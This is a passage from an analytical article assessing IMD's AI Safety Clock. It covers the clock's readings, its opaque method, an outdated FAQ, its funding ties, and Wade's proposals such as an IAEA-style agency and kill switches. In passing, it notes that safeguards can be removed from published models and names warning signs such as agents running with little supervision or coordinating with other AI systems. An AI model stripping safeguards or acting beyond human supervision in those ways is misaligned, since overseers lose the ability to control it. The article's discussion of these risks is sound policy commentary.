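| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 | AI weapons, GPT-5, agents in large companies, humanoid robots |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 | Four major model releases in 25 days, wider use of agents, military AI |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026. IMD called the four-minute move in September 2025 the biggest leap yet and said that risk was escalating faster. But that move came almost seven months after the previous one, so the clock had advanced fewer minutes per month than before, and it slowed again afterwards. It also slowed if each move is measured as a share of the minutes that were left. The clock therefore does not seem to follow the pace that IMD describes.

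IMD may also count some developments twice. In September 2025 it wrote that agents had moved from experimentation to mainstream deployment, and in March 2026 it used almost the same words to describe the defining change of the previous six months.

IMD cited the spread of open models as a reason for moving its AI Safety Clock forward in both December 2024 and February 2025. EPFL, in the same city, promotes openness as a way to make AI trustworthy. They can both be right, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model, but that matters more for a model near the frontier than for Apertus.

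### Can anyone check the clock?

Outsiders cannot reproduce a reading. IMD says it uses a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, together with desk research and expert opinion. Its description of the method gives no scores for the three factors, no weights and no rule for converting them into minutes. News is also an imperfect measure of danger, because coverage of AI grows with public interest too. Publishing a score for each factor at every update would help a lot, because readers could see which factor had changed and debate the change.

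It is just as unclear what would move the clock back. In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade writes that the clock moves away from midnight whenever meaningful guardrails are put in place. He gives the EU's AI Act as an example, and says the veto of a California AI safety bill moved the clock closer. Yet the published reading was 29 minutes both before and after the veto, and no update has moved it back. In March 2026 IMD reported that the EU had begun to enforce the Act, with heavy fines, but did not say whether this had reduced the clock's move towards midnight.

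For the next move, IMD is watching for agents that run continuously across organisations with little supervision, and for models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. These are sensible warning signs, but IMD has not said how it would decide that one of them had appeared.

The clock's FAQ is also out of date. It still gives the reading as 29 minutes and lists the vetoed California bill, SB 1047, among promising regulatory efforts. It also misstates the AI Act's computing threshold as a rate per second instead of a total. These errors don't prove that the readings are wrong, but they make it harder to trust a tool that is supposed to track regulation in real time.

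IMD defends the clock by saying that it should "raise awareness, not alarm" and does not predict anything. IMD also argues that combining the judgements of several independent experts is more reliable than trusting one method. That is reasonable, but IMD would have to show who the experts are and how much they disagree. Wade went further in TIME, writing that the clock is "based on hard data". That claim is hard to reconcile with IMD's own FAQ, which says there are few, if any, true experts on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

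### Funding and policy advice

According to IMD (2024), the centre behind the clock started with a grant from TONOMUS, a technology subsidiary of NEOM, the city that Saudi Arabia is building. The centre took the company's name, Wade held a TONOMUS professorship, and TONOMUS and IMD each had three seats on the advisory board. Wade said the research would be free and independent. IMD has since removed the company's name from the centre and no longer states on the centre's page who funds it.

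Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* criticizes both the funding and the idea of IMD's clock. It argues that the Bulletin has many experts publishing research behind its clock while IMD has nothing comparable, and that talk of AI wiping out humanity is hype that distracts from present harms. The comparison with the Bulletin is fair, but the funding argument is weaker. Gizmodo does not show that TONOMUS influenced any reading, and a company that sells AI infrastructure has no obvious interest in frightening people about AI. The danger could also be real even if the clock is badly made.

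Wade's main proposal is an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit AI systems and enforce common safety standards. He also wants countries to coordinate their laws so that companies cannot simply choose the country with the loosest rules, and wants developers to include risk specialists in their teams from the start. In TIME he calls for kill switches to stop systems that behave unpredictably. A kill switch only works if someone responsible controls the computers running the model, so it would do little about a model that anyone can download, such as Apertus.

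Researchers disagree about whether uncontrolled AI is years away or will never arrive, and Wade (2024), in *We are at the make or break moment on AI regulation*, treats that uncertainty as a reason to act now. In *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need*, Wade (2026) argues on commercial grounds that most companies are far from exhausting the technology they already have. If so, a slowdown would hurt them less than they might fear, although AI developers and their investors would still have a lot to lose.
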